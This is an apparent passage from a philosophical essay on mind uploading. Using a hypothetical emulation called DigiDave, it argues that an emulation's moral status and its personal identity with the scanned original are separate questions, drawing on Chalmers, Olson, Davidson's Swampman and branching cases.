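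Many people who study the subject think an emulation could be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting how likely it was that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences. The median answer was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. Most also doubted that a computer without experiences could have welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who already took digital minds seriously, so the median for experts generally is probably lower. The estimate also concerns only what is possible in principle, and a particular scan might have missed something important.

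### Deciding without knowing

Dave and the clinic will both have to act before anyone settles these arguments. Dave needs to know how likely he is to survive. If living on without consciousness doesn't count as surviving, two things have to be true: DigiDave must be conscious, and he must also be Dave. So

P(survival) = P(conscious) × P(same person, given conscious)

Suppose Dave thinks there is a 60% chance that DigiDave will be conscious, and a 40% chance that a conscious DigiDave would be him. Then, by his estimates, his chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%.

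The clinic's manager agrees with these figures and is short of storage. If a conscious being with a mind like Dave's has full moral status, there is a 60% chance that deleting DigiDave would kill somebody, and the only benefit would be some disk space. The manager shouldn't do it, even if the chance were much lower. The philosopher Anders Sandberg suggested to Gizmodo that it might be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as whatever it emulates. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals.

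More recent writers have asked how likely consciousness must be before precautions are due. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) reports that Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed that decisions affecting an animal should take its sentience into account wherever it is a realistic possibility, and that their work informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that when the potential harm is severe, a probability of around one in a thousand is enough for a being to deserve moral consideration, and the manager's 60% is about 600 times that.

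Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, apply this kind of reasoning to an imaginary emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. Even a 1% chance, they add, would require the company to justify what it did to her, since airlines and drinks manufacturers may not expose people to anything like that risk. They also compare her to a coma patient who is probably conscious. They think it would be wrong to do something to the patient that would hurt if he were conscious, even if he later turned out not to be.

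Emma's case is compelling partly because of its scale. She goes through many human lifetimes of processing and the company makes many copies of her, whereas there is only one DigiDave. But Emma also spends a long time in a state like dreaming or psychosis before her mind works properly, and that could happen to DigiDave if his scan were poor. He might then resemble Dave poorly but still be able to suffer. So flaws in an emulation can reduce the chance that Dave survives much more than they reduce the need for precautions.

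Precaution has limits. If the clinic caught fire and a firefighter could save either the server or a nurse, the firefighter would have good reason to save the nurse, because there is only a 60% chance that the server contains a person. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) also denies that the precautionary principle obliges anyone to recognise artificial persons. But the principle does support not hurting DigiDave, and not destroying him when the alternative is easy, as it often will be. Sandberg points out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people can stop an emulation and restore it from a backup, so a manager who needs the processor could at least keep the file.

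Dave's own decision looks very different, because if he is healthy and the scan would destroy his brain, he would be giving up the rest of his life for a 24% chance of another. If he cares only about the expected value of his own future, the emulated life would have to be more than four times as good as the one he gave up to justify the scan (1 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2). Most people in his position would refuse. Dave can consistently refuse the scan and insist that nobody delete an emulation somebody else has made, because in both cases he is declining to risk a life for too little in return.

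Uncertainty about consciousness can look very like a belief that emulations matter but aren't the original person. Even if Dave were certain that a conscious DigiDave would be him, a 60% chance that DigiDave is conscious would leave Dave with a 40% chance of death, which is enough to put off most healthy people. Uncertainty about identity lowers the chance of survival further. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that DigiDave is conscious, and 70% likely that he is Dave if he is conscious, should put Dave's chance of survival at only 49%, slightly less likely than not, even though they think each claim is probably true.

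Doubt about consciousness probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it among people who are confident that an emulation would be conscious. At the experts' median estimate of 88%, this doubt lowers the chance of survival by only about an eighth, so any larger reduction has to come from doubt about identity. The philosophers' answers about the teletransporter also suggest that doubt about identity matters, since there is little doubt in that case that the person who comes out would be conscious.

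The calculation also doesn't help people who are sure of both answers. Someone may be certain that DigiDave is conscious and that he isn't Dave. She thinks it would be wrong to delete him, as it would be wrong to kill any stranger, and that Dave's chance of survival is zero. Better evidence about consciousness in silicon wouldn't change her mind, because she already accepts everything Chalmers says about consciousness. Accepting it doesn't commit her to thinking that Dave survives, since Chalmers himself denies that personal identity is an organizational invariant.

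## Why moral status does not settle identity

### Dave's twin

Chalmers has a short argument for this denial. Suppose that Dave has a perfect twin, whose body matches his molecule for molecule. The twin's brain has the same organisation as Dave's, so if Chalmers is right about consciousness, the twin also has the same kinds of experiences. Yet there are two of them. If somebody shoots the twin, Dave survives. If somebody shoots Dave, Dave dies, however well the twin is doing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

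1. If personal identity were an organizational invariant, anyone with the same causal organisation as Dave would be Dave.
2. Dave's twin has the same causal organisation as Dave.
3. Dave's twin is not Dave, because one of them could be dead while the other was alive.
4. So personal identity is not an organizational invariant.

Chalmers grants that his twin's survival might be some consolation, but he thinks his own death would still be a much worse outcome from a selfish point of view. Similarly, a man facing a firing squad may be glad that his twin will look after the children, but he knows that he himself will still die.

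Dave's twin matters morally as much as Dave does, even though he is a different person. Shooting either of them would be murder. So there is nothing odd in saying that DigiDave matters as much as Dave without being Dave.

A psychological theorist can accept every step of the argument and still hold that DigiDave is Dave, because DigiDave's memories came from Dave's brain through a scanner, while the twin got nothing from Dave. The argument removes only one bad reason for that view, which is that DigiDave works just as Dave did, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does more.

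Someone could also deny that the twin is a different person. Chalmers describes an extreme view on which having the same kind of conscious states is enough for survival, so it doesn't matter much to Dave whether a killer destroys his body or his twin's. Some transhumanists, who hope to lengthen and improve human life through technology, come close to this view when they say that a person is a pattern of information. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that this would have to mean Dave and his twin are two instances of a single person, like two copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a bullet would destroy one instance and leave the person unharmed.

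Olson's main objection is that patterns don't change. If someone moves the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern itself doesn't become round. Dave does change, since he falls asleep and wakes up, so he can't be a pattern, though he may well have one. Walker avoids this problem by distinguishing types from tokens, so that the twin is the same type as Dave but a different token. But this concedes the point at issue, because the bullet destroys the token, and Walker agrees that losing it is a real loss.

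### What many can share and only one can be

The twin is one example of a general difference. Most accounts base a being's moral status on its characteristics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts that appeal to sophisticated capacities as nonrelational, because on these accounts a being's own abilities are enough to give it full moral status. Any number of beings can have such a capacity. If a billion people can reason about what to do, all of them have the status that comes with that ability, and nobody has less status because the others have it too.

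Unlike having moral status, being Dave is a matter of identity over time, which relates someone who exists now to someone who existed earlier. Identity is symmetric, so if the man in the dock is the boy in a school photograph, then the boy is the man. It is also transitive, which caused trouble for the student, the lawyer and the old woman. Together, these properties make identity one to one. Suppose that two people now living, x and y, were both the boy in the photograph. By symmetry, the boy would be y. Since x is the boy, x would be y by transitivity, and there would be only one person.

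Unlike identity, having the same moral status is not a one-to-one relation, since every ordinary adult on earth has the same moral status as Dave. The two relations are easy to confuse because both are symmetric and transitive.

No description of what DigiDave is like can show that he is Dave, however complete it is. Suppose the clinic records everything about him as he wakes in a virtual bedroom: the state of every circuit, each memory, his mood, how the ceiling looks to him. Now suppose a faulty disk happens to fill up with the same ones and zeros as Dave's file, and a technician runs it in an identical virtual bedroom. The result, Fluke, is exactly like DigiDave, so the clinic's description fits him too, down to his memory of Dave's wedding. But nothing in Fluke came from Dave. Even psychological theorists, who are the readiest to say that DigiDave is Dave, should deny that Fluke is, because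 they require later mental states to depend causally on earlier ones. Since the description is also true of Fluke, it can't entail that whoever fits it is Dave.

The clinic could instead add that a scanner made DigiDave's file from Dave's brain last Tuesday, which isn't true of Fluke. But this fact concerns DigiDave's origin, not what he is like, and theorists of identity disagree about whether such an origin is enough to make him Dave. A biological theorist will say it isn't, because Dave's organism stayed on the table. A further-fact theorist may say that even the whole history doesn't settle the question.

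How a being came to exist seems to make no difference to its moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle about origins implies that DigiDave and Fluke have an equal claim not to be deleted, since they differ only in how they came to exist. But most theories of identity are about history, which this principle treats as irrelevant to status. Olson gives the example of the Rosetta Stone. A replica made today could match it atom for atom, but masons would not have carved the replica in the second century BC.

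An individual can keep his identity while losing what gave him his moral status. Walker imagines a piano falling on someone's head and leaving him in a permanent vegetative state. Those who think that a continuing body is sufficient for identity will say that he still exists, although he no longer thinks at all. If full moral status requires the present ability to reason, he has lost that status.

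### A computer person and a person who moves into a computer

Olson distinguishes two assumptions. The AI assumption is that there could be a computer person, a being with a mental life like ours, including self-consciousness, that exists because someone programmed a computer in the right way. The personal-identity assumption is that you and I could become computer people. This presupposes the AI assumption, since nobody can become something that can't exist, but the AI assumption doesn't imply it. Olson notes that there could be gods even if no human being could become one. Similarly, there could be a next world full of people just like us, but this wouldn't explain how a man whose body has decayed in its grave could get there.

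Olson complains that transhumanists tend to defend the AI assumption at length and then see little reason to doubt that we could move into a computer ourselves. The arguments in the previous section about neurons and silicon all concern the AI assumption. Even if the arguments for it succeeded completely, they would show only that somebody wakes up in the clinic's computer, not that this is the original person.

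The personal-identity assumption also has a consequence that someone concerned only with DigiDave's moral status can ignore. Before the scan, Dave was a man and the computer was a separate machine that had never had a thought. Suppose that running the emulation makes the machine itself conscious. If Dave has also moved into it, the machine now contains two thinkers with the same apparent memories. Dave remembers his wedding, while the computer only seems to remember it, and neither could tell which he was. Olson finds this absurd and infers that if people can move into computers, no computer can itself be conscious, though it may house someone who is.

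One could dispute this inference, but it shows how much more the personal-identity assumption requires. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to torture DigiDave need only say that a machine became conscious, while anyone who thinks Dave survived has to explain what kind of thing Dave is, such that he could once be in a human body and later in a rack of processors.

Walker makes the same separation by imagining a future in which thinking computers already have rights but people still wonder whether they would survive uploading. He adds that a dualist who thinks conscious thought takes place in a soul could believe that God gives souls to computers. She would then readily accept that DigiDave has a mind and counts morally. But scanning Dave's neurons wouldn't capture his soul, so she would conclude that DigiDave has a different one. Very traditional beliefs about the mind are therefore compatible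 with full moral status for emulations, but not with survival by scanning.

Walker also answers the common suspicion that denying DigiDave is Dave comes from prejudice against machines. Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he rejects what he calls "substratism", the idea that being made of one material gives a being higher moral standing than being made of another. But he points out that rejecting substratism doesn't settle what a person's identity consists in. A biological theorist may think that Dave is flesh by nature and could never be made of anything else. She needn't think that flesh is *better*, and she can consistently demand the same legal protection for DigiDave as for her own children.

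### If status depends on relations

The contrast so far has relied on the idea that moral status depends on what a being is like, which some philosophers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* distinguishes accounts based on individual attributes from accounts based on membership in the human species. Other philosophers appeal to social ties. If moral status depends on species membership or social ties, it is relational, as identity is, and the two may depend on the same relation.

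Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees with philosophers of biology who treat a species as a historical entity, so that a dog must be born of other dogs, not merely resemble them. No human being gave birth to DigiDave, so on this understanding he probably isn't human, whatever his mind is like. Stanley Benn thought that membership in the human species was both necessary and sufficient for full moral status, a view that would deny that status to DigiDave, but also to intelligent aliens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that such accounts should count sophisticated capacities as a separate basis for full status, and DigiDave could qualify on that basis.

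Basing status on species makes it depend on things outside the individual. Jeff McMahan imagines that cognitively enhanced chimpanzees come to outnumber ordinary ones. If chimpanzees get their status from what is normal for their species, the ordinary ones would rise in status without changing. Many people find this hard to believe, but even if it is true, status still wouldn't settle identity. Billions of people belong to the human species, so proving that DigiDave was human wouldn't show which human he was.

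DigiDave has a stronger claim to moral status on accounts that appeal to social ties. Elizabeth Anderson bases rights partly on membership in human society, which she thinks a being can have without being human, and partly on the capacity to get along with moral agents by mutual accommodation. Delon bases personhood itself on relations between beings who share a community and can wrong or be wronged by one another, and he intends his account to allow for nonhuman persons. After a few weeks in Dave's old office, DigiDave would have many such relations. For example, his colleagues would make him promises and could wrong him by breaking them. But he would have formed these ties himself since waking, and he could have them whether or not he was Dave.

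The usual objection to basing moral status on special relationships is that moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason to protect the being that has it, while a special relationship gives a reason only to those in it. A human baby's relationships would give a Martian outside them no reason not to kill the baby. Likewise, DigiDave's friendships might explain what his friends owe him, but not why a stranger mustn't delete him.

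The tie between parent and child does threaten the separation between moral status and identity. Eva Kittay thinks that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. DigiDave says that he is the son of Dave's mother, and if this is true, it is presumably because he is Dave. If he had no other claim to moral status, nobody could grant him status as her son without also granting that he was Dave. However, accounts based on special relationships normally also count sophisticated capacities, such as reasoning and caring about things, and DigiDave has those. His status would depend on who his mother was only if these capacities counted for nothing by themselves.

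### Swampman

A more radical challenge is that history may matter to whether a being has a mind at all. In "Knowing One's Own Mind", Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. This replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, moves into Davidson's house, and appears to greet his friends and write philosophy, without anyone noticing anything wrong.

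According to Davidson, however, Swampman can't recognise his friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean anything by the word "house" either, because he never learned it from houses or from people who talked about them. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could be said to have any thoughts.

Davidson's reasoning draws partly on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth. A woman on Earth learns the word "water" from water. Her physical double on another planet learns it from a different liquid that looks the same. When each says "here's a glass of water," they mean different things, although nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference. Davidson infers that we identify a thought partly by its relations to things outside the thinker. Swampman has no past dealings with anything, so his thoughts have nothing to be about.

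Millikan agrees that Swampman doesn't think, but she holds that a personal past isn't enough for thought. An organ counts as an eye because of what it is for, and in her view evolution gives our organs their purposes. Swampman has no ancestors, so his brain has no purpose, and thinking is no more its function than any other use it could have, such as making soup. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so Millikan concludes that what happens in it is neither true nor false and therefore isn't thought.

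If Davidson or Millikan is right, a perfect description of a being's present state leaves out something that may bear on its moral status. If status depends on reasoning or self-awareness, the being's past would then matter too. Fluke, whose file came from a faulty disk, would be in Swampman's position and might have no thoughts when he first woke. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that origins don't affect status would therefore have to be applied carefully, because their principle covers only beings alike in function and experience, and a difference in origin could mean a difference in what a being can do with its mind.

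DigiDave has a stronger claim than Fluke to be able to think. He uses the word "house" as he does because Dave learned it among houses and a scanner copied the result. That may be enough history for him to think about houses. People acquire many concepts from others, and Millikan herself counts contact with people who have dealt with a thing as part of a normal route to thinking about it. A chemistry student can think about molybdenum because her teacher's teachers handled some, without becoming any of them. Likewise, DigiDave could owe his ability to think to Dave's past without being Dave, and so could any other emulation made from the scan.

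But if copied history doesn't count, DigiDave would start out as Swampman does. In a footnote, Davidson allows that an accidentally or artificially created object could think, and says that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history. After some months of dealing with people and things, DigiDave would have thoughts about them. He would also have moral status, if thought is enough for that, but nothing in those months would have made him the man who died on the clinic's table. Millikan's further requirement is harder to meet, because it isn't clear whether an emulation's parts inherit the purposes of the neurons they stand in for. If they don't, DigiDave never thinks, and his moral status would depend on whether he could still suffer. Davidson's argument is about meaning and thought, and doesn't show that Swampman feels no pain.

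Swampman supports the separation between moral status and identity in a way that the twin doesn't. While Dave is alive, someone could suspect that the only reason his twin isn't Dave is that Dave still exists. Davidson is dead by the time Swampman walks out of the swamp, so there is no other candidate for being Davidson. Swampman still isn't Davidson on any theory that requires a causal connection, because nothing about him came from Davidson. People who think that Swampman has a mind, and that it would be wrong to hurt him, therefore have an example of a being with moral status who is not the person he takes himself to be.

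Two objections give reason not to trust intuitions about Swampman very far. Millikan reports that biologists laugh at the story, because large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when the right ingredients merely collide. *Why Swampman Would Not Even Get as Far as Thinking It Was Davidson* argues that the thought experiment is self-defeating because it doesn't properly account for Swampman coming into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. These objections matter less for DigiDave, because engineers, not luck, would make him resemble Dave. The twin argument doesn't depend on the Swampman story.

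### If being a person means lasting over time

Identity might still be part of moral status itself. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself "the same thinking thing, in different times and places", which is close to Tooley's idea of a continuing subject. If only a being with a past and a future can be a person, DigiDave may seem to need Dave's past to be a person.

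DigiDave, the emulation of Dave, can be a person without being Dave, because he soon has a past of his own. By the evening of his first day, he can remember the morning and plan for the next day, and he is right to think that he is the same thinking thing that was there at breakfast. If he isn't Dave, he is wrong about how far back he goes, but that error doesn't stop him being a person. Someone who sincerely "remembers" a previous life as an Egyptian priest has a false belief about her past, yet she is still a continuing subject with full moral status. Locke's definition of a person requires DigiDave to be the same as somebody earlier, and he meets it by being the same as DigiDave an hour ago.

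Some accounts of moral status mention identity. To include babies, they give full status to any being that can develop sophisticated capacities while remaining the same individual. Suppose that DigiDave is badly confused when he starts up and takes a month to reason like an adult. On these accounts, he could have full status during that month, as a baby does, provided that he remains the same individual as he develops. This condition doesn't depend on whether he is the same person as the man who was scanned.

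DigiDave's moral status could depend on his identity if a faulty scan left him permanently able to feel pleasure and pain but unable to reason or plan. Some people think that a human being who permanently loses sophisticated capacities keeps full moral status, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear how to defend this view. If the view is right and DigiDave is Dave, he has full status because he used to be able to reason. If he is someone new, he never had those capacities, and his claim may be no stronger than that of an animal with a similar mind. Even so, we couldn't use his moral status to find out whether he is Dave, because the clinic would have to decide that before it knew what it owed him.

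## The view that the emulation is a new person

Even if the clinic concludes that DigiDave has full moral status, many philosophers would still say that Dave died in the scanner and that DigiDave is a new person with Dave's memories. They can accept that DigiDave thinks and feels as Dave did. Their arguments often rely on cases in which the clinic ends up with more than one candidate for being Dave.

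### When the original gets up and goes home

Chalmers leans towards optimism but presents an argument for pessimism that starts from a harmless scan. The original, BioDave, gets up from the table, and the emulation, DigiDave, wakes in the computer.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
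3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

A scene in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* makes premise 1 hard to deny. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, signs up with a company that will copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but after the scan he is still in the same body, with the same tumour. The android takes over his legal identity, and Jake goes to a colony on the moon to live out the time he has left. Susan Schneider discusses the novel in Nautilus, in an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. She allows that the android may be a person, but thinks he is no more Jake than an identical twin would be.

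Olson also imagines kidnappers who will scan Dave's brain without harming him, make an emulation from the data, and torture either the original (BioDave) or the emulation (DigiDave). The pain will be equally bad, and they let Dave choose beforehand who suffers it. Olson says that in this position he would far rather they tortured the emulation, and suspects that if he were completely selfish he wouldn't care what happened to it. Torturing DigiDave would be just as wrong, so this preference doesn't mean that he matters less. It suggests that people facing a harmless scan don't expect to be the emulation. Olson admits that his reactions to such cases could be mistaken.

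DigiDave will disagree. He remembers lying down in the clinic and then waking in the computer, so as far as he can tell, the procedure worked. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* criticizes people for letting the biological person's verdict override the upload's. That criticism is partly fair. Each of them would feel sure of being Dave whoever was right, so neither man's conviction is good evidence.

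To be Dave, DigiDave needs a stronger claim than BioDave's, and an equal one isn't enough. If both of them are Dave, then they are the same person, although by evening one is in a pub and the other is in a virtual bedroom thinking about something else. If only one of them is Dave, BioDave has the stronger claim, because he has all the memories and character that DigiDave has, and Dave's body as well.

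The case for premise 2 is that the clinic takes the same readings and builds the same emulation from them whether the scan is harmless or destructive. The only difference is what happens to the original body. Suppose the scan is harmless and a nurse then gives BioDave a fatal injection. It would be strange if the injection made DigiDave into Dave. A destructive scan takes the readings and kills the body in one step, and it is hard to see why doing both at once would make DigiDave into Dave either.

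Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer is to treat the case like one in which surgeons divide a brain between two bodies. The optimist can then say, as Parfit does, that Dave is identical to neither of the resulting men, but that his relation to each of them contains what matters in survival. An optimist who gives this answer no longer claims that DigiDave is Dave.

### Two emulations from one scan

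Olson's branching problem doesn't depend on BioDave. Suppose the scan destroys Dave's brain and the technicians load the file into two computers. Call the people who wake up in them A and B.

1. A and B came from Dave in exactly the same way, so if either of them is Dave, both are.
2. If Dave = A and Dave = B, then A = B.
3. But A and B are two people. The clinic could switch one off and leave the other running.
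4. So neither A nor B is Dave.
5. When the clinic loads the file into a single computer, it does just what it did to produce A.
6. So the person in that computer isn't Dave either.

Line 2 uses the same reasoning as the photograph example, where two living people couldn't both be the boy. Someone could question line 1 and say that A is Dave and B isn't, but Olson can't see what would make that true, since B inherited everything from Dave that A did. David Lewis avoided the problem by supposing that two people had shared Dave's body all along. Most psychological theorists prefer to dispute the step from two computers to one, in lines 5 and 6.

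The same problem can arise without scanning. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would divide the two halves of a patient's brain, as they already do in some cases of severe epilepsy, and connect each half to an empty artificial one. If the patient's consciousness spread into the artificial halves, the surgeons could then detach those and join them together. This might avoid any break in consciousness, but the two biological halves and the artificial pair could then be three separate conscious beings. If each of them were the patient, all three would be the same person, so one couldn't die while the others lived.

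### Ruling out rivals

The usual reply to the branching problem is that a later person is Dave if he is psychologically continuous with Dave *and nobody else is*. Sydney Shoemaker and Parfit both put forward versions of this condition. Under it, a single emulation run by the clinic is Dave, but if the clinic runs two, neither is. So the fact that neither of two emulations is Dave no longer shows that a single one isn't, because the single emulation has no rival.

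Olson objects that the condition has no rationale. Suppose A's computer is in Leeds and B's is in Perth. If the technicians in Perth had gone home early, Dave would have woken up in Leeds. Under the condition, he is dead because they stayed and switched on B, even though this had no effect on the machine in Leeds. The only reason seems to be that otherwise one person would be two. That is logically impossible, but this doesn't explain why a procedure that normally keeps someone alive should fail when somebody repeats it on the other side of the world.

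A defender might point out that about one early embryo in 200 splits into identical twins, who are not numerically identical with each other or with the embryo they came from. The blog post suggests that the original embryo may have stopped existing and been replaced by two new ones. So perhaps branching can end a thing's existence without injuring it. But an embryo's cells separate when it splits, whereas starting an emulation on a computer in Perth does not physically divide the original person in Leeds.

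Worse, the condition implies that Dave would cease to exist even if the scan were as harmless as an MRI. Afterward, BioDave and DigiDave are both psychologically continuous with Dave, so by this rule neither of them is Dave, and there is nobody else he could be. The man who drives home from the scan is a new person. Olson adds that Martians could be scanning your brain right now and running the result on their own computer. You would then stop existing, and nobody would notice, including the person who took your place. It is very hard to believe that a man can die this way while his heart keeps beating and his train of thought carries on, so the bare rule against branching fails as a theory of survival.

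Closest-continuer theories do better here. In the best-known version, Robert Nozick's, a later person is Dave if he grew out of Dave in the right way, is closely enough related to him, and is more closely related to him than any rival is. After a harmless scan, BioDave is more closely related to Dave than DigiDave is, so BioDave is still Dave, and neither the clinic nor the Martians have killed anyone. After a destructive scan, a single emulation can still be Dave, but if there were two equally good ones, neither would be Dave, and he would no longer exist.

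Olson answers a reply of this kind without discussing Nozick. If Dave can survive a destructive scan, he can survive without any of his body, so Olson asks why having the body should decide which man is Dave when both are alive. He thinks the only reason to say it does is to avoid an implausible result.

The charge seems a little unfair. Closeness can come in degrees, and a body could add to it without being necessary. A nephew may inherit a house only if there is no son, and putting the son first isn't arbitrary. But the comparison also shows why the theory is uncomfortable, since a nephew who inherits the house when the son dies doesn't become the son.

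Chalmers says some will find it unacceptable that this makes a person's survival extrinsic, meaning that it depends on things outside the person. Wang (2026) makes the same objection in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*. For example, DigiDave might wake at noon while BioDave lies under anaesthetic in the next room, with a doctor due to decide at one o'clock whether to revive BioDave. On this view, the doctor's decision, rather than anything about DigiDave's own mind or how the clinic made him, determines whether DigiDave is a middle-aged husband or a new person an hour old, even if the doctor never goes near the computer.

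The closest-continuer theory can consistently handle the harmless scan, but those who adopt it have to give up the idea that Dave's survival depends only on how he is related to whoever wakes. Someone who thinks identity is partly a matter of convention, as it may be for clubs and ships, can accept that it also depends on who else exists. Dave probably can't, because he wanted to know whether he would wake up, and it is difficult to see how that could depend on which other people woke up too.

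### A replica or the man himself

Olson's other problem arises even with only one emulation at a time. In his example, somebody scanned Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951, and the British Wittgenstein Society and its Austrian counterpart each have a copy of the scan. The British have decades of questions about his work, but they want to put them to a replica. They fear that the interrogation would be traumatic and feel that Wittgenstein suffered enough for philosophy in his lifetime. The Austrians want Wittgenstein himself, to attract foreign visitors.

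To make a replica of Wittgenstein, the British society must load the scan into a suitable computer and run it, producing a conscious person with the mental life Wittgenstein had when he was scanned. The Austrian society must do exactly the same to bring Wittgenstein himself back. So if uploading can move people into computers, bringing Wittgenstein back is no different from making a new person who is just like him. Olson takes it as beyond dispute that an original differs from a copy, so he concludes that something has gone wrong.

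(The British plan is no kinder than the Austrian one, if an emulation has full moral status. A perfect replica would find the questions as traumatic as Wittgenstein would, and would have as good a claim to be left in peace.)

Someone who accepts the rule against branching has odd advice for the British, which is to run the scan on two computers at once. Neither of the resulting people would be Wittgenstein, and the society would have two replicas.

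A better reply is that the British are asking for a replica, which a scan can't provide. On this view, whoever wakes up from a scan of Wittgenstein is Wittgenstein, and a replica would have to come about in some other way, as Fluke did when a faulty disk happened to fill with the right data. This preserves the difference between an original and a replica, but it makes people unlike other things. Anyone who wants a good replica of the Rosetta Stone starts by measuring the Stone, and nobody thinks that good enough measurements would make the result the Stone itself.

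For some things, though, copying is enough to preserve them. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) compares a novelist with a painter, both of whom hope their work will survive. The novelist has no reason to mind if the first printed copy burns, as long as there are others, but the painter would mind losing the original very much, however good the reproductions. Goldwater attributes the difference to a novel being an abstract object, which many physical copies can contain, whereas a painting is one particular thing.

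Goldwater compares uploading a person to sending a fax. A fax machine sends instructions for marking another piece of paper at the other end, and the original paper stays where it is. A clinic that scans Dave's brain is also sending instructions, so Goldwater argues that it can upload Dave only if Dave is the information and not the thing that carries it.

Goldwater thinks this conflicts with all the leading theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, because they all treat a person as a particular. A psychological theorist may object that Dave could be a particular that has first one body and then another. Goldwater considers a similar suggestion, that a faxed letter is a material object made first of one sheet of paper and then of another. In between, the letter would have to be made of signals that are invisible, almost weightless and travelling at close to the speed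 of light. Dave would have to go through a similar stage between the scanner and the computer.

### What kind of thing Dave is

Olson doesn't think either of his problems is fundamental. Both arise equally for the teletransporter, which doesn't involve computers, and gradual uploading may avoid them. If uploading is impossible, he thinks, there must be a reason beyond its awkward consequences. His explanation is that Dave is a material thing, and you can't move a material thing, such as a shoe, by sending information about it. A material thing can change all its matter gradually, as living bodies largely do, but not all at once, and ordinary uploading transfers none of Dave's matter to DigiDave.

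Olson thinks that Dave is an organism. When Dave looks in the mirror, he sees an animal that has his size and weight and does everything he does. The simplest explanation is that he is that animal. The scan may leave the animal unharmed, kill it, or scatter its atoms, but it never turns the animal into a file. If Dave is an organism, he was also once an embryo of a few dozen cells, which is not true of any computer. If the scan kills Dave, his widow can consistently believe that he is dead and that DigiDave should have full rights.

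The main difficulty for the organism view is a case in which only the brain survives. Suppose surgeons destroyed the rest of Dave's body but kept his brain working normally. His thoughts would continue, and most people would say that he did too, although very little of the animal was left. This is a reason to reject the organism view, but it gives little support to the claim that DigiDave is Dave, because the clinic either left Dave's brain intact or cut it into slices, and DigiDave is not that brain in either case.

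A psychological theory of personal identity doesn't guarantee that DigiDave is Dave either. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the wide version, later mental states may depend on earlier ones through any sort of cause. On the narrow version, the cause must be a brain, or at least a single piece of mental hardware, that lasts throughout. Weber suggests that the narrow version has the best claim to be the standard view of personal identity. On that version, scanning Dave's brain and running the emulation on a new computer doesn't preserve his identity, even if it preserves every memory.

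Weber and Olson both explain the need for lasting hardware by immanent causation, which requires a thing that continues to exist to be largely responsible for its own continuing. The present state of Dave's brain, for example, results mainly from its state a moment ago, though food and doctors can help. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled centuries ago and somebody put its original matter back in the same arrangement, Weber thinks the result would be a replica, since the restorer would be responsible for its shape. DigiDave's first state likewise comes from new hardware that technicians have set up according to a record. Weber is more hopeful about gradual uploading, where the old parts have time to assimilate the new ones.

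Schneider requires that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. Jake Sullivan walked into the laboratory, had his scan, walked out and flew to the moon, all in an unbroken path. If he had become the android instead, he would have jumped instantly from one place to another. Schneider points out that if we add this requirement to a psychological theory, nobody can survive by any kind of uploading, and the company's only customers would be people who wanted a replacement.

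Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi argued in 2012 that uploading would involve a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't have such gaps. Olson says he can't understand why they think material things can't have them. He suspects that if such gaps are impossible, it is because of immanent causation.

The gap in time between the original person and the emulation may well not be the main problem. If a watchmaker leaves a watch in pieces for a week, the watch arguably doesn't exist during that week. The customer still gets her own watch back, because its wheels and springs have lasted throughout. She wouldn't get it back if he melted it down and built another from his drawings, even if he did so instantly. Uploading seems more like the second case.

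This won't persuade someone who thinks people differ from shoes and watches in this respect. Some philosophers hold that Dave is a material thing distinct from his body, as a statue may be distinct from the lump of clay it is made of, and that he can come to be made of something else entirely as long as his mental life continues. Olson replies that they have only asserted that Dave can survive without material continuity and haven't explained how.

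That is true, but Olson argues from how material things in general behave, and his opponents think that having a mental life makes Dave an exception. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, goes further than Olson and doubts that copying mental states could move anyone into a computer, whatever we are now.

Further-fact theorists, by contrast, think that A and B could match in every physical and psychological respect, have the same history, and still differ in that A was Dave and B wasn't. So they can reject line 1 of the branching argument without needing a rule against rivals. Their view is attractive because Dave's question about whether he will wake seems to have a definite answer, even when all the facts about brains and memories don't settle it.

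But if being Dave depends on something that no scanner records, the clinic can't tell whether it has moved it. This is a better argument for doubt than for denial, and further-fact theorists do seem to be divided. Chalmers reports how philosophers in the 2009 survey answered the question about the teletransporter:

| Theory of personal identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
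| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |

### Wang's dilemma

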